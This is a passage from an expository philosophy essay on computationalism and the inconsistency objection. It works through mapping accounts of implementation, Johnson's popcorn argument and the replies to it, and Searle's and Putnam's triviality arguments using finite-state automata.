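# Can physical systems be mapped consistently onto computations? The inconsistency objection to computationalism and the strongest replies

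## What does it mean for a physical system to perform a computation?

Computationalism is the view that mental states, including conscious ones, consist in performing certain computations. If it is true, a brain is in pain because of the computation it performs, and a machine that performed the same computation would be in pain too. So computationalism requires facts about which physical systems perform which computations. A computation is an abstract pattern of steps. To connect it with a brain or a laptop, someone has to pair physical states with steps in the pattern, and there may be many ways to do this. Critics who raise the inconsistency objection argue that different pairings give conflicting answers about what one system computes, and hence about whether it has a mind or suffers, and that there is no principled way to choose between them.

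The mathematics of computation is well established. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others gave precise definitions of what an algorithm can compute, and the definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this mathematics mostly leaves aside how a physical system could carry out a computation. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs implementation. An account of implementation should explain why a calculator computes and a rock apparently does not. A system does not count as computing just because we can simulate it on a computer, as scientists do with rivers.

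In *Implementation and Interpretation*, Williams (2023) separates three questions that philosophers often run together: how an abstract computation relates to a physical system, what a particular system computes, and what distinguishes systems that compute from those that do not. The inconsistency objection mainly concerns the first two questions. If the relation between computations and physical systems is too easy to satisfy, there may be no single answer to what a particular system computes.

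### Computationalism, functionalism and computational sufficiency

Functionalism is the broader view that mental states are whatever states play certain causal roles, whether or not those roles are computational. Tissue damage, for example, tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause writhing, complaint and avoidance. For a functionalist, any state with that role is pain, whatever material it occurs in. Williams recounts that Hilary Putnam developed the view in the 1960s against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Putnam objected that creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain. He also described the causal roles using the instruction table of an abstract machine, which is a large part of why functionalism and computationalism are hard to separate today.

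A functionalist can still reject computationalism. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (writing as eschwitz) describes two ways to do so. The first is to require concrete causes and effects. A computer model of an oven cannot cook a turkey, and a functionalist may likewise hold that pain has to produce actual screaming and avoidance, whereas a computationalist would accept any outputs with the right abstract pattern. The second is to hold that some of the causal relations that matter for a mind are not computational.

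Computationalism also goes further than the claim that the brain computes. Computationalists believe that a system has a mind because of the computation it performs. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, contrasts minds with digestion. On his account, every physical system implements some computation, including a stomach. But another system could perform the stomach's computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion.

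Computational sufficiency is the claim that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Computationalism implies it, because if pain consists in a computation, then performing that computation is enough for pain. Someone could accept sufficiency without accepting computationalism, by thinking that a mind always accompanies the right computation but is not just that computation. The inconsistency objection bears most directly on sufficiency, because sufficiency is what lets us infer from what a system computes that it has a mind.

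The labels vary between writers. Seth's "computational functionalism", in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, is roughly computational sufficiency applied to consciousness. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini carefully separates functionalism, computationalism and their combination because the differences affect what counts as evidence. A discovery that neurons compute, for example, would support the claim that the brain is a computing system but would not show that computing is enough for a mind.

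### Automata and mappings

Much of the debate concerns a simple kind of computation, the finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and input. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) states computational sufficiency as the claim that, for some class of automata, anything that implements a member of the class has a mind.

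Erickson (2025), in *Finite-State Machines*, defines such a machine by five components:

- a finite set of input symbols;
- a finite set of states;
- a transition function δ, where δ(q, a) is the state that follows state q when the input is a;
- a start state;
- a set of accepting states, which are the final states that count as the answer "yes".

For example, Erickson describes a Swiss railway clock, ignoring its second hand, as an automaton with 720 states (one for each minute in twelve hours) and one input, the electrical signal that moves the minute hand.

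The parity machine is an even smaller automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd. The University of Washington lecture slides *More Moore/Mealy machines* call its two states Even and Odd. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 switches it. If we number Even as 0 and Odd as 1, the transition function for state q and input a is δ(q, a) = (q + a) mod 2, the remainder after dividing q + a by 2.

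It is easy to prove that the machine works. It starts in Even, which is correct because it has read no 1s. Suppose the state is correct after some number of inputs. If the next input is 0, neither the count of 1s nor the state changes. If the next input is 1, the count changes between even and odd, and the state switches with it. So the state is correct after every input.

None of this mentions anything physical. To connect the machine with an object we need a mapping, also called an interpretation, which is a rule that assigns computational states to physical states. The simple mapping account is the view that any mapping under which physical changes mirror the computation's steps is enough for implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the account to Putnam's papers of the 1960s and its name to Peter Godfrey-Smith. As Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, sets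 it out, the account has two parts. There is a grouping of the system's exact physical states into types, with a function f from those types to the states of the computation. And the following condition holds:

If the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = m, and the computation takes m to m′, then the system goes from p to a physical state p′ with f(p′) = m′.

For a machine with inputs, f must also assign input symbols to physical inputs, and m′ is the state that δ gives for m and the input. Chalmers (2012) uses a stronger version of this condition, in which the system's being in p must *reliably cause* it to enter p′. Under the simple mapping account, p′ only has to follow p. This leniency allows Putnam and John Searle to argue that even a rock or a wall runs nearly any program.

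### A lamp as a parity machine

A lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off, and off if it is on. We divide time into short intervals with at most one press in each, then map off to Even, on to Odd, a press to 1 and no press to 0. The parity machine has two states and two inputs, so there are four transitions to check.

| Lamp now | Button | Lamp next | Parity machine's transition | Match? |
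|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | no press | off | Even, 0 → Even | yes |
| off | press | on | Even, 1 → Odd | yes |
| on | no press | on | Odd, 0 → Odd | yes |
| on | press | off | Odd, 1 → Even | yes |

In the second row, f(off) = Even, f(press) = 1, and δ(Even, 1) = Odd. The lamp goes from off to on, and f(on) = Odd, as the condition requires. The other three rows also satisfy the condition, so the lamp implements the parity machine under the simple mapping account.

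If the lamp is off and we press, wait, press and press again, it goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on. It ends up on because the number of presses, three, is odd. Lecture notes from Indiana University likewise treat an electric switch as an automaton because an odd number of toggles inverts its position and an even number leaves it unchanged.

The simple mapping account sets no condition on purpose or use, so the manufacturer need not have intended the lamp to count anything. The account also does not fix the labels. If we leave the start state open, mapping off to Odd and on to Even passes the same four checks.

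### Many physical states, one computational state

"Off" describes many physical states. The bulb may be cold or still warm from the last use, a finger may or may not be resting on the button, and the atoms in the casing never have quite the same arrangement twice. Treating all of these as the single state *off* is called coarse-graining, which means grouping many exact physical states into one larger state. Almost every mapping needs coarse-graining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinary physical descriptions give a system uncountably many states, while computational descriptions give it at most countably many, so the two cannot be paired one-to-one.

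Coarse-graining by itself creates no inconsistency, because a mapping is a function and so never assigns two computational states to one physical state. Putting the warm lamp and the cold lamp both in Even only leaves out detail, just as a thermometer reading leaves out how each molecule is moving. A conflict requires two mappings that assign different computational states to the *same* physical state and are equally justified. Computationalists also depend on coarse-graining. Without it, two laptops could hardly ever run the same program, because no two laptops are physically identical.

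Not every grouping works. In *Another State Diagram Example*, Tarnoff designs a push-button light whose circuit checks the button at each clock pulse. The circuit has four states: off with the button up, on with the button down, on with the button up, and off with the button down. The obvious grouping puts the two *off* states into Even and the two *on* states into Odd.

Now suppose we map "the button is down at the pulse" to 1. If the light is on and the button was up, a button that is down at the next pulse turns the light off. If the light is on and the button was already down and is still being held, the light stays on. Both cases have the same computational state and input but lead to different computational states. The condition fails, so the circuit does not implement the parity machine under this mapping.

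We can fix this by mapping 1 to a *new* press, meaning that the button is down at this pulse and was up at the last one. Holding the button then counts as 0, and all the transitions are correct. This change is harmless because people ordinarily mean a new press when they talk about pressing a button. But the example shows how much can depend on the choice of mapping, even for a system as simple as a light bulb.

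### Four things that "consistent" might mean

The question of whether there is a consistent mapping from physical systems to computations has at least four readings.

A rule for assigning computations should satisfy *non-contradiction*. It should never imply that a system both performs and does not perform a certain computation, or that it both has and lacks a mind. Performing two computations at once is not in itself a contradiction. Chalmers (2012) mentions that the computer on his desk is running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

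*Observer-independence.* What a system computes should not depend on who interprets it or why. Chalmers (1996) argues that if having a mind is an objective matter, the distinctions on which implementation rests must be objective too. He grants in the 2012 paper that implementation is "interest-relative" to a very limited extent, because no single mapping gives *the* computation that an object performs. But he considers it "entirely objective" whether the object implements a given computation.

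The rule should be *selective*, excluding most computations for most systems. This is weaker than requiring that rocks compute nothing. Chalmers, for example, accepts that every physical system implements the trivial one-state automaton. Selectivity protects the use of computation in explanation. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that sorts a list slowly because it uses selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, instead of the faster mergesort. If the laptop implements every sorting method at once, its use of selection sort can no longer explain why it is slow.

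*Uniformity* requires one rule to apply to all systems at all times, with no special provision for each case. A mapping that holds only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of the conditions in the room, is not uniform. Chalmers (1996) remarks that we would not call gravity a law if it held only for those seven minutes. Some philosophers would accept a weaker requirement. Curtis-Trudel takes up Gottlob Frege's observation that a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we are counting cards and one if we are counting packs. Each answer is definite once the context has settled what to count. Curtis-Trudel argues that, similarly, a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it, and the context can provide good grounds for choosing one.

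A rule can meet some of these standards and fail others. The simple mapping account is uniform, because it applies the same condition to everything. It is observer-independent, because whether a suitable function exists does not depend on anyone's interests. It is also free of contradiction, because such a function either exists or does not. But if Putnam and Searle are right, it is barely selective. A rule on which each device performs whatever computation its designer intended would be highly selective, but it would make computation depend on designers' intentions and imply that brains, which nobody designed, compute nothing.

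## What is the inconsistency objection, and is it a real contradiction?

If the simple mapping account excludes almost nothing, then something that nobody would call a computer might perform the computation of a mind in agony. Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, gives the example of shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some ad hoc interpretation, the moving kernels simulate a person being tortured, and under other interpretations they do not. Johnson thinks a computationalist has no clear answer to whether you tortured anyone, because "you both did, and did not, torture someone." He admits that the example sounds ridiculous, but he believes the same problem comes up all the time, because there is no principled, objective way to derive which computations a physical system performs.

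The torture interpretation is a gerrymandered mapping, meaning one built case by case to force a match with a chosen computation. Much of the later debate is about whether such mappings should count.

### A theory that compiles to physics

Johnson wrote the essay at the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience. It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017). The Foundational Research Institute was a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering, including possible suffering in simulated brains and future machines. Johnson mainly criticized the writings of its co-founder Brian Tomasik, who holds that consciousness is certain computations seen from the inside.

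A group that wants to reduce suffering has to be able to identify it. Johnson objects that computationalism does not "compile" to physics. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, if a theory of suffering compiled to physics, we could use it to tell from a physical description of a system whether the system is suffering, without having to decide how to interpret it. In a comment under the essay, Johnson extends this requirement to ethics. If an ethical system does not compile cleanly to physics, he expects its adherents' values to drift as their definitions change.

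Tomasik had already conceded much of this. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Tomasik says functionalism moves from physics to computations and then to moral value, whereas some physicalist views go from physics to value directly. He then calls physics real and objective but computations "fictional and 'observer-relative'". "Observer-relative" is John Searle's term for what is true only relative to someone's interpretation or use. Tomasik makes one exception, for the equations of physics that the system itself follows.

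Elsewhere Tomasik says that every physical process is a computation, because it leads from input conditions to output conditions in a regular way, and that readers could substitute "physical processes" for "computations" throughout his essay. Johnson replies that this is wrong, loosely worded, or about hypercomputation, which is computation that no Turing machine can perform. On a more charitable reading, "computation" means the system's own physical evolution, and the remark fits the exception that Tomasik makes for the equations of physics. But computationalists would then lose most of what they want, because two laptops with different chips would no longer perform the same computation when they run the same program.

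Tomasik wants to know which "flavors of computation" matter most. Johnson uses the concession to argue that this task is "provably impossible" if no system has an objective computation. He offers no proof of his own and relies on Gordon McCabe, who wrote about computer simulations in the mid-2000s, for a more formal argument.

### McCabe's argument from electronic states

McCabe's argument has two parts. One concerns the relation between a computer's logical states and its exact electronic states. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ logical states, one for each string of 0s and 1s. Each logical state is a coarse-graining of many exact electronic states, since a range of voltages counts as a 1. We can pair the logical states one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 (a bijection), but we can't do this with the exact electronic states, because there are far more than 2ⁿ of them.

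The other part concerns what the bits stand for. McCabe points out that bits represent numbers only under an interpretation, and that there are many interpretations. The bits 110, for example, stand for 6 in ordinary binary, 3 if the leftmost digit is the smallest, and −2 in two's complement, a standard code for negative numbers. McCabe infers that the numbers are not objective physical properties of the machine, so there is no objective relation between the changing bits and the changing quantities in the system being simulated. On his view, a simulation exists only as an electronic process in the computer's circuits.

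This is a good argument against the idea that a computer simulating a storm is, by its own nature, about a storm. It is weaker against computationalism about minds. A computationalist can say that a mind depends on the pattern of transitions between states and that it does not matter what number each state stands for. Suppose a system implements a machine with transition function δ under the mapping f, and let σ be any renaming of the machine's states. Then under the mapping that applies f and afterwards σ, the system implements a machine with transition function δ′, where

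δ′(σ(q)) = σ(δ(q)).

Changing the names of the states doesn't change the diagram of states and arrows. Three bits have eight logical states, which can be paired with eight numbers in 8! = 40,320 ways, and every pairing gives the same diagram apart from the names. In the popcorn case, by contrast, the mappings are supposed to lead to different diagrams.

### Later versions

Euan McLean has since reached a similar conclusion by a slightly different route. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, he reports that his confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80% to about 30%. He takes computationalists to claim that the right program is necessary and sufficient for conscious experience and determines every aspect of it. He argues that computation is fuzzy and part of how we describe a system, whereas consciousness is a feature of the system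 itself. He assumes there is an objective fact about whether a physical process has an experience and what the experience is like, so if computation is not objective in this way, consciousness cannot be computation. He calls this difficulty "algorithmic arbitrariness" and considers it the most pressing problem for computational functionalism.

McLean's argument requires only a difference in kind between computation and consciousness, not two conflicting conclusions about the same system. But even on the simple mapping account, whether a mapping exists does not depend on anyone's map. Which mapping we use may depend on us, so McLean also has to show that computationalists need to choose one.

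Johnson (2024), in *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness*, argues that atoms are a sturdier foundation for a theory of consciousness than bits. He now says there are many ways to build a given computation and many ways to interpret a given physical system as computing, with no privileged way to choose. Computationalists welcome the many ways to build a computation, since this lets creatures with different bodies share a mental state. Only the many interpretations of one system are a problem for them. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, similarly argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process.

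### The objection in numbered steps

The popcorn argument seems to need the following premises, though Johnson does not number them. Let T be a computation that is sufficient for the experience of being tortured, and N a computation that is not sufficient for any suffering.

1. Whether a system suffers depends only on which computations it performs.
2. Which computations a system performs depends on mappings from its physical states to computational states.
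3. There is a mapping from the shaken popcorn to T, and another from the shaken popcorn to N.
4. No physical fact makes one of these mappings correct and the other incorrect.
5. So the physical facts, together with computationalism, do not settle whether the popcorn suffers.
6. But there is a fact about whether the popcorn suffers, and the physical facts settle it.
7. So premise 1 is false.

McLean states his version of premise 6 openly. Tomasik rejects it, at least in part, because he thinks "consciousness" is a loose category, like "life", whose boundary we have some freedom to draw. Anyone who thinks popcorn cannot really simulate torture will deny premise 3.

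Two very different claims could support premise 3. One is the conclusion of a triviality argument, that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation. Putnam and Searle argued for claims of this kind, and if they are right, the popcorn implements T along with almost every other computation. The other is computational indeterminacy, the narrower claim that one real computer fits several different computations equally well. *Pondering computation in the real world* gives the example of a half adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the result on a red and a green light. Suppose red stands for the twos digit and green for the ones digit. With inputs 1 and 0, only the green light comes on, and the answer is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, only the red light comes on, and the answer is 2. If we swap what the lights stand for without changing the circuit, the same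 inputs give 2 and then 1, which is not addition.

Evidence for indeterminacy is easy to find, but it does not show that a device's readings differ over whether anything suffers. The half adder has two readings, and nothing suffers on either. To show that problems like the popcorn problem come up all the time, Johnson needs ordinary devices that have one reading with suffering and another without.

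The charge that the verdicts about suffering conflict is a further one, and it does not follow from either of these claims. If every system performed every computation, every system would perform T. Computational sufficiency would then give the same verdict about all of them, that they suffer, which would be very strange but would not be a conflict.

### Excess and contradiction

On the simple mapping account, the popcorn case itself contains no contradiction. "The popcorn performs T" means that some mapping from the popcorn to T exists, and "the popcorn performs N" means that some mapping from the popcorn to N exists. Both can be true. To contradict the statement about T, we would have to show that no mapping to T exists, and finding a mapping to N doesn't show this. Similarly, the same letter P in a word-search puzzle can begin PAIN when read across and PEACE when read down, so finding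 PEACE is no evidence that PAIN is absent.

The same holds for suffering. To say that N involves no suffering means only that performing N is not enough for suffering, so a system that performs N may still suffer. Chalmers's desktop computer runs a clock program and a text editor at the same time, and the machine can edit text even though the clock program does not. So if the popcorn performs both T and N, a computationalist who accepts any mapping should say that it suffers. The first half of Johnson's sentence, that you did torture someone, follows, but the second half does not.

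The popcorn case, then, produces too many computations rather than a contradiction. This is still a problem, because if a shaken bag of popcorn is in agony, the bag on the shelf presumably is too, and the theory loses the selectivity that would make it useful. But while a contradiction would refute the premises by itself, an excess of computations counts against them only if we add the claim that popcorn does not suffer, which nearly everyone believes. A computationalist can also hope to remove the excess by accepting fewer mappings.

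Johnson needs another premise to get a real contradiction, such as the claim that each system performs exactly one computation. Tomasik phrases his concession this way when he denies that "the computation that this physical system is implementing" has any objective meaning. If the popcorn performs exactly one computation, and any mapping is enough to establish which one it is, then that computation is both T and N, which is impossible. But Chalmers and others already deny that a system performs only one computation, and they could treat the contradiction as another reason to deny it.

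A second candidate is that performing N rules out suffering. This looks more plausible if N is instead the computation of someone lying contentedly on a beach. On McLean's definition, the program fixes every aspect of the experience, so T brings agony and N brings contentment without any pain. Both can be true if the popcorn has two minds, just as one house can contain one person in pain and another who is not. A contradiction also requires the assumption that one physical system has at most one stream of experience at a time. This may well be true of healthy brains, but a computationalist has a reason to reject it as a general rule, because one computer can run two programs at once, and if programs are enough for minds, it could have two minds at once.

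We could also avoid contradiction by saying that the popcorn performs T relative to one mapping and N relative to another, as a house can be to the left of one observer and to the right of another. Curtis-Trudel, who holds a context-relative view like this, argues that particular claims about implementation remain substantive even if every system implements every computational model. This seems reasonable when an engineer is explaining why a laptop is slow. It is much harder to accept for suffering, because whether the popcorn is in agony would depend on how somebody regards it. Realists like McLean would say that this gives up the observer-independence they need in the case of suffering.

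The objection is therefore stronger as a dilemma than as a charge of contradiction. If any mapping counts, there is far too much computation and suffering. If only some mappings count, computationalists need a standard for which ones, and if suffering does not depend on our interests, the standard must not either. This is the gap between premises 4 and 5 in the numbered argument. That neither mapping is uniquely correct leaves the question of suffering open only if a mapping must be uniquely correct to count.

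### Does computationalism need a one-to-one mapping?

One reply to the dilemma is to doubt that the popcorn has a mapping to T in any sense that matters. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter AlexMennen took this line, suspecting that essentially all of the computing would have to happen in the interpretation. To build the mapping, we would first have to work out every step of T ourselves, then pair the first arrangement of kernels with the first step, the second with the second, and so on. The popcorn contributes only a series of distinguishable moments, which the pages of a calendar could supply just as well. AlexMennen thought it should be possible to define precisely the sense in which brains and computers carry out computations that popcorn does not, and later writers on complexity have taken up that task.

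He also found McCabe's argument weak as a defense of the popcorn case. Nobody disputes that many slightly different physical states can carry out the same computation, but it does not follow that an arbitrary physical system can reasonably count as carrying out an arbitrary computation.

Johnson answered that his point holds without a *bijective* mapping between physical states or processes and computational ones. AlexMennen disagreed. He had claimed only that most physical systems have "a very limited collection" of computations that we can reasonably interpret them as performing. This does not mean that each physical process has exactly one computation, let alone that each computation has exactly one physical process.

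AlexMennen is right to object to the one-to-one requirement. It would rule out coarse-graining, which computationalists depend on and which creates no conflict by itself, so anyone who imposes it is assuming that computationalists are wrong.

A bijection would not solve the problem either. Suppose a system had exactly eight physical states and a computation had exactly eight states. There would be 40,320 bijections between them, because we can assign the labels in any order. Most of these would probably be excluded because they don't match the computation's transitions, but mappings that are not one-to-one can be excluded for the same reason.

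In the forum version of his essay, after quoting McCabe, Johnson attributes the room for subjective interpretation to the lack of an exact "bijective" mapping. The version on the Qualia Research Institute's site has "objective" in place of "bijective", which suggests that objectivity may be his real concern. The argument needs an objective mapping, but the fact that many electronic states correspond to one logical state does not show that we lack one.

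AlexMennen's reply is incomplete, mainly because he does not define "reasonably". Even a limited collection of readings can also contain a troublesome pair. If a system has only two reasonable readings, and one of them is T, we still need to know whether it suffers. The computationalist's best answer is probably the one from the previous section, that the system suffers if *any* of its reasonable readings is sufficient for suffering. With a limited collection, this no longer leads to suffering everywhere. So the position is consistent and could also be selective, as long as there is an objective standard for which readings are reasonable.

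Johnson became less categorical as the discussion went on. In his essay, he had ruled out any agreement about suffering on Tomasik's terms, "not now, not ever". In the thread, he said that AlexMennen's claim was not ridiculous on its face, that many people had tried and failed to formalize it, and that formalizing it might be impossible but would be valuable in many fields. Tomasik linked to a paper that seemed to him to argue for the claim, though he had not read most of it. Johnson agreed that it supported the idea that progress was possible, but he still doubted the paper's starting assumption that we can treat a physical system as a digital automaton. He thought this would be hard to apply to quantum systems and to brains, with their messy levels of abstraction.

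Johnson himself pointed to a proposal by Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman. As he understood it, the longer a physical system and a computational system evolve in step, the more confident we can be that one implements the other. This test seems useful when we fix the mapping in advance, because each further step could prove the mapping wrong. But it can't rule out a mapping that we build afterwards. If we are free to pair each new arrangement of kernels with whatever step of T comes next, the popcorn will stay in step with T for as long as we continue.

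Tomasik also offered what he called a steelman, or strongest version, of the popcorn case. He argued that separating normal computations from shaken popcorn requires conditions on what counts as a valid interpretation, and that these conditions make the theory more arbitrary. He does not claim a contradiction here, and the objection would apply even if AlexMennen's limited collection exists. It did not trouble Tomasik much, because he thinks that what we value is already complicated and somewhat arbitrary, so a few conditions on interpretation add little. Johnson and McLean cannot dismiss it so easily, because they think there is a fact about who suffers, and an arbitrary condition could get that fact wrong. In private correspondence, Tomasik had also told Johnson that some high-level interpretations of physical systems are more "natural" and useful than others. Johnson agreed and encouraged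 him to work out a systematic account of which ones.

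## How can a rock be said to run every program?

Johnson's popcorn argument depends on a mapping from the kernels to the computation of someone being tortured, but he doesn't construct one. Philosophers had been arguing for decades that such mappings exist for almost any object. The early arguments relied on the amount of activity inside ordinary objects. Hilary Putnam then gave a method for building the mapping that requires little of the object.

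### A pail of water and a wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss came up with an early example, which William Lycan published in 1981. A transparent plastic pail of spring water stands in the sun. Convection currents move through the water and bacteria breed in it, and both processes involve far more activity at the molecular level. If we chose suitable molecular events to count as the inputs, outputs and states, some of this activity might match a human being's program for a short time by chance. A functionalist would then seem committed to saying that the water is briefly the body of a conscious being. Lycan thought that virtually any object contains enough activity for this, which would push the functionalist into panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere.

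The pail example shows at most that a match is conceivable. Nobody has found the matching molecules, and a lot of activity doesn't guarantee the right kind. Mark Sprevak, a philosopher who has compared the main triviality arguments, objects that we would need a reason to think such an odd implementation actually occurs.

Searle (1990) went further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claiming that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. His reason was that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall is "isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar", meaning that the two match step for step. He added that a big enough wall implements any program, including any that the brain implements.

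Searle's general principle in 1990 was weaker than this example. He wrote that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. This is hardly controversial, since a computer running the program is such an object. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* quotes the 1992 version, in which Searle extends the claim to *any* sufficiently complex object.

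Searle doesn't say which molecules are involved. Jack Copeland, who defends computationalism, worked out how someone could build the mapping to show what is wrong with it. As Scheutz describes the procedure, we first choose parts of the wall to stand for a computer's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. We then run WordStar on a real computer and record every register's contents at each step. Finally, we pair these contents, step by step, with the states of the chosen parts of the wall during successive intervals. Under this labeling, the wall goes through the same changes as the computer.

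Copeland objects that the real computer did all the computing. AlexMennen later suspected the same in the popcorn example. We can assign the labels only after the computer has finished, and they apply only to the period we recorded. Scheutz agrees that something must be wrong with the result, because otherwise "computer dealers would be selling walls".

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He didn't think this would help computationalists much, because he considered computational descriptions observer-relative under any such definition.

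### Putnam's two assumptions

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof of his claim that "[e]very ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton", where "realization" means implementation. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* describes this as his most influential and strongest formulation. Putnam used the claim to attack functionalism, a view he had once held.

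An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock in a field. Its *maximal state* is its complete and exact physical condition. Putnam assumes two principles about such systems. According to the Principle of Physical Continuity, physical states change continuously. This principle has only a minor role in the proof, where Putnam uses it to argue that each state of the rock causes the next.

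The proof depends much more on the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, according to which an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state at two different times. Putnam argues that this holds because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock always reaches the system and affects its exact state. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, so a system could repeat a state. He accepts the principle anyway, because a theorem about every system that never repeats would still be a strong result. Even the lamp in the parity example returns to the same state only after coarse-graining, which makes the principle less surprising.

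### Seven minutes of a rock

Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and no inputs, and its rule is that A leads to B and B leads to A. If it starts in A, it goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam maps the states of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 onto this sequence as follows.

1. He divides the time into seven one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so every instant falls in exactly one interval.
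2. He defines s₁ as the set of all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ as the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Physicists represent maximal states as points in a *phase space*. Over the seven minutes the rock traces a path through this space, and each sᵢ is one stretch of the path.
3. He defines a larger physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and another, *b*, as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Logicians call a state defined with "or" in this way a disjunction.
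4. He maps *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Minute starting | Rock is in | Larger physical state | Computational state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | *b* | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | *a* | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | *b* | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | *a* | A |

All six transitions, three from A to B and three from B to A, follow the automaton's rule. So the rock implements the automaton under the simple mapping account.

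The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior guarantees that the mapping is a function. If the rock returned at 12:01:30 to exactly the state it was in at 12:00:30, that state would belong to both s₁ and s₂, so the mapping would have to assign it both A and B.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Let q₁ be its start state and δ its transition function, so that qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ). Divide the time into as many intervals as the run has steps, and set f(sᵢ) = qᵢ. The rock goes from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, and

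f(sᵢ₊₁) = qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ) = δ(f(sᵢ)),

which is the condition that the simple mapping account imposes. For a run of a million steps, we use a million shorter intervals. Searle needed a big enough wall, but Putnam could use a pebble.

The rock also implements other automata during the same seven minutes. One of them cycles through three states, X, Y and Z. If we map s₁, s₄ and s₇ to X, s₂ and s₅ to Y, and s₃ and s₆ to Z, all six transitions are again correct. The first mapping puts the rock in the same computational state at 12:00 and 12:02, but this one puts it in two different states, so it doesn't just rename the first automaton's states.

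Some critics object that Putnam's physical states vary with time. Chalmers considers this a misreading, because Putnam uses the times only to pick out the states. The state s₃ is a fixed set of physical conditions, so a rock that was in one of those conditions at midnight would also be in s₃. A fairer objection is that *a* and *b* are gerrymandered, which is true, but the simple mapping account has no rule against that.

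### One run of a machine without inputs

Putnam argues that *b* follows *a* and also that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain time and the conditions at the rock's boundary at that time. From this the being can work out the rock's exact state. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, it can also work out what the rock will do next.

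Chalmers replies that the being shouldn't be allowed to use the later boundary conditions, because they include everything that will reach the rock from outside in the next minute. The rock's current state, *a*, doesn't determine what that will be. This seems right, so Putnam has shown only that one state follows the other, but that is all the simple mapping account requires.

The theorem establishes that for any automaton without inputs and any system that never repeats a maximal state, there is a mapping under which the system goes through one run of the automaton. This leaves out much of what we usually mean by running a program.

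Putnam's construction leaves out *other starting states*. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so the construction pairs nothing in the rock with C or D, and half of the automaton's rule has no physical counterpart. The rock still passes the simple mapping account's test, because it is never in a state that maps to C or D and so never makes a wrong transition from one.

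The mapping also leaves out *inputs*. In the parity example, the button presses took the lamp through the sequence off, on, on, off, on. A rock can match this sequence over five minutes if we map s₁ and s₄ to Even and the other three intervals to Odd, but nothing about the rock corresponds to the button. A two-state automaton without inputs could not produce this sequence, because Odd leads to Odd the first time and to Even the second.

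WordStar also takes keyboard input, so Putnam's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. If we fixed all the keystrokes of one session in advance and treated each moment of the session as a separate state, we would get an automaton without inputs. The rock would implement it, but this automaton would be more like a recording of WordStar than the program itself.

The theorem also doesn't cover internal parts. The state of a real computer consists of the contents of many registers, and what one register holds next depends on what others hold now. Putnam pairs whole states of the rock with whole states of the automaton, so no piece of the rock has to correspond to any particular register.

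Even with these limits, the theorem could support the popcorn argument. A simulation of a person being tortured in a closed, simulated room needs no inputs once it has started. If we describe it as an automaton whose states have no parts, Putnam's method gives a mapping from the popcorn to one run of it. A computationalist can reply, as Chalmers does, that no automaton this simple is enough for a mind, and can add that the simulated person depends on how the parts of the simulation interact. This reply limits which computations are sufficient for minds, and even someone who keeps the simple mapping account can make it.

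### What Putnam gets when he adds inputs and outputs

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any physical system implements every automaton with the same relations between inputs and outputs. He thought that we are free to group internal states as we like, but that our purposes generally restrict what can count as an input or an output. A rock can't receive a typed question or print an answer, so he didn't claim that it implements every automaton of this kind.

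The method hardly changes. We map the system's first interval to the automaton's start state, and each later interval to the state that the automaton's rule gives for the previous state and the input just received. In symbols, qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, xᵢ), where δ is the rule, qᵢ is the previous state and xᵢ is the input. The outputs already match because we chose a system that behaves correctly.

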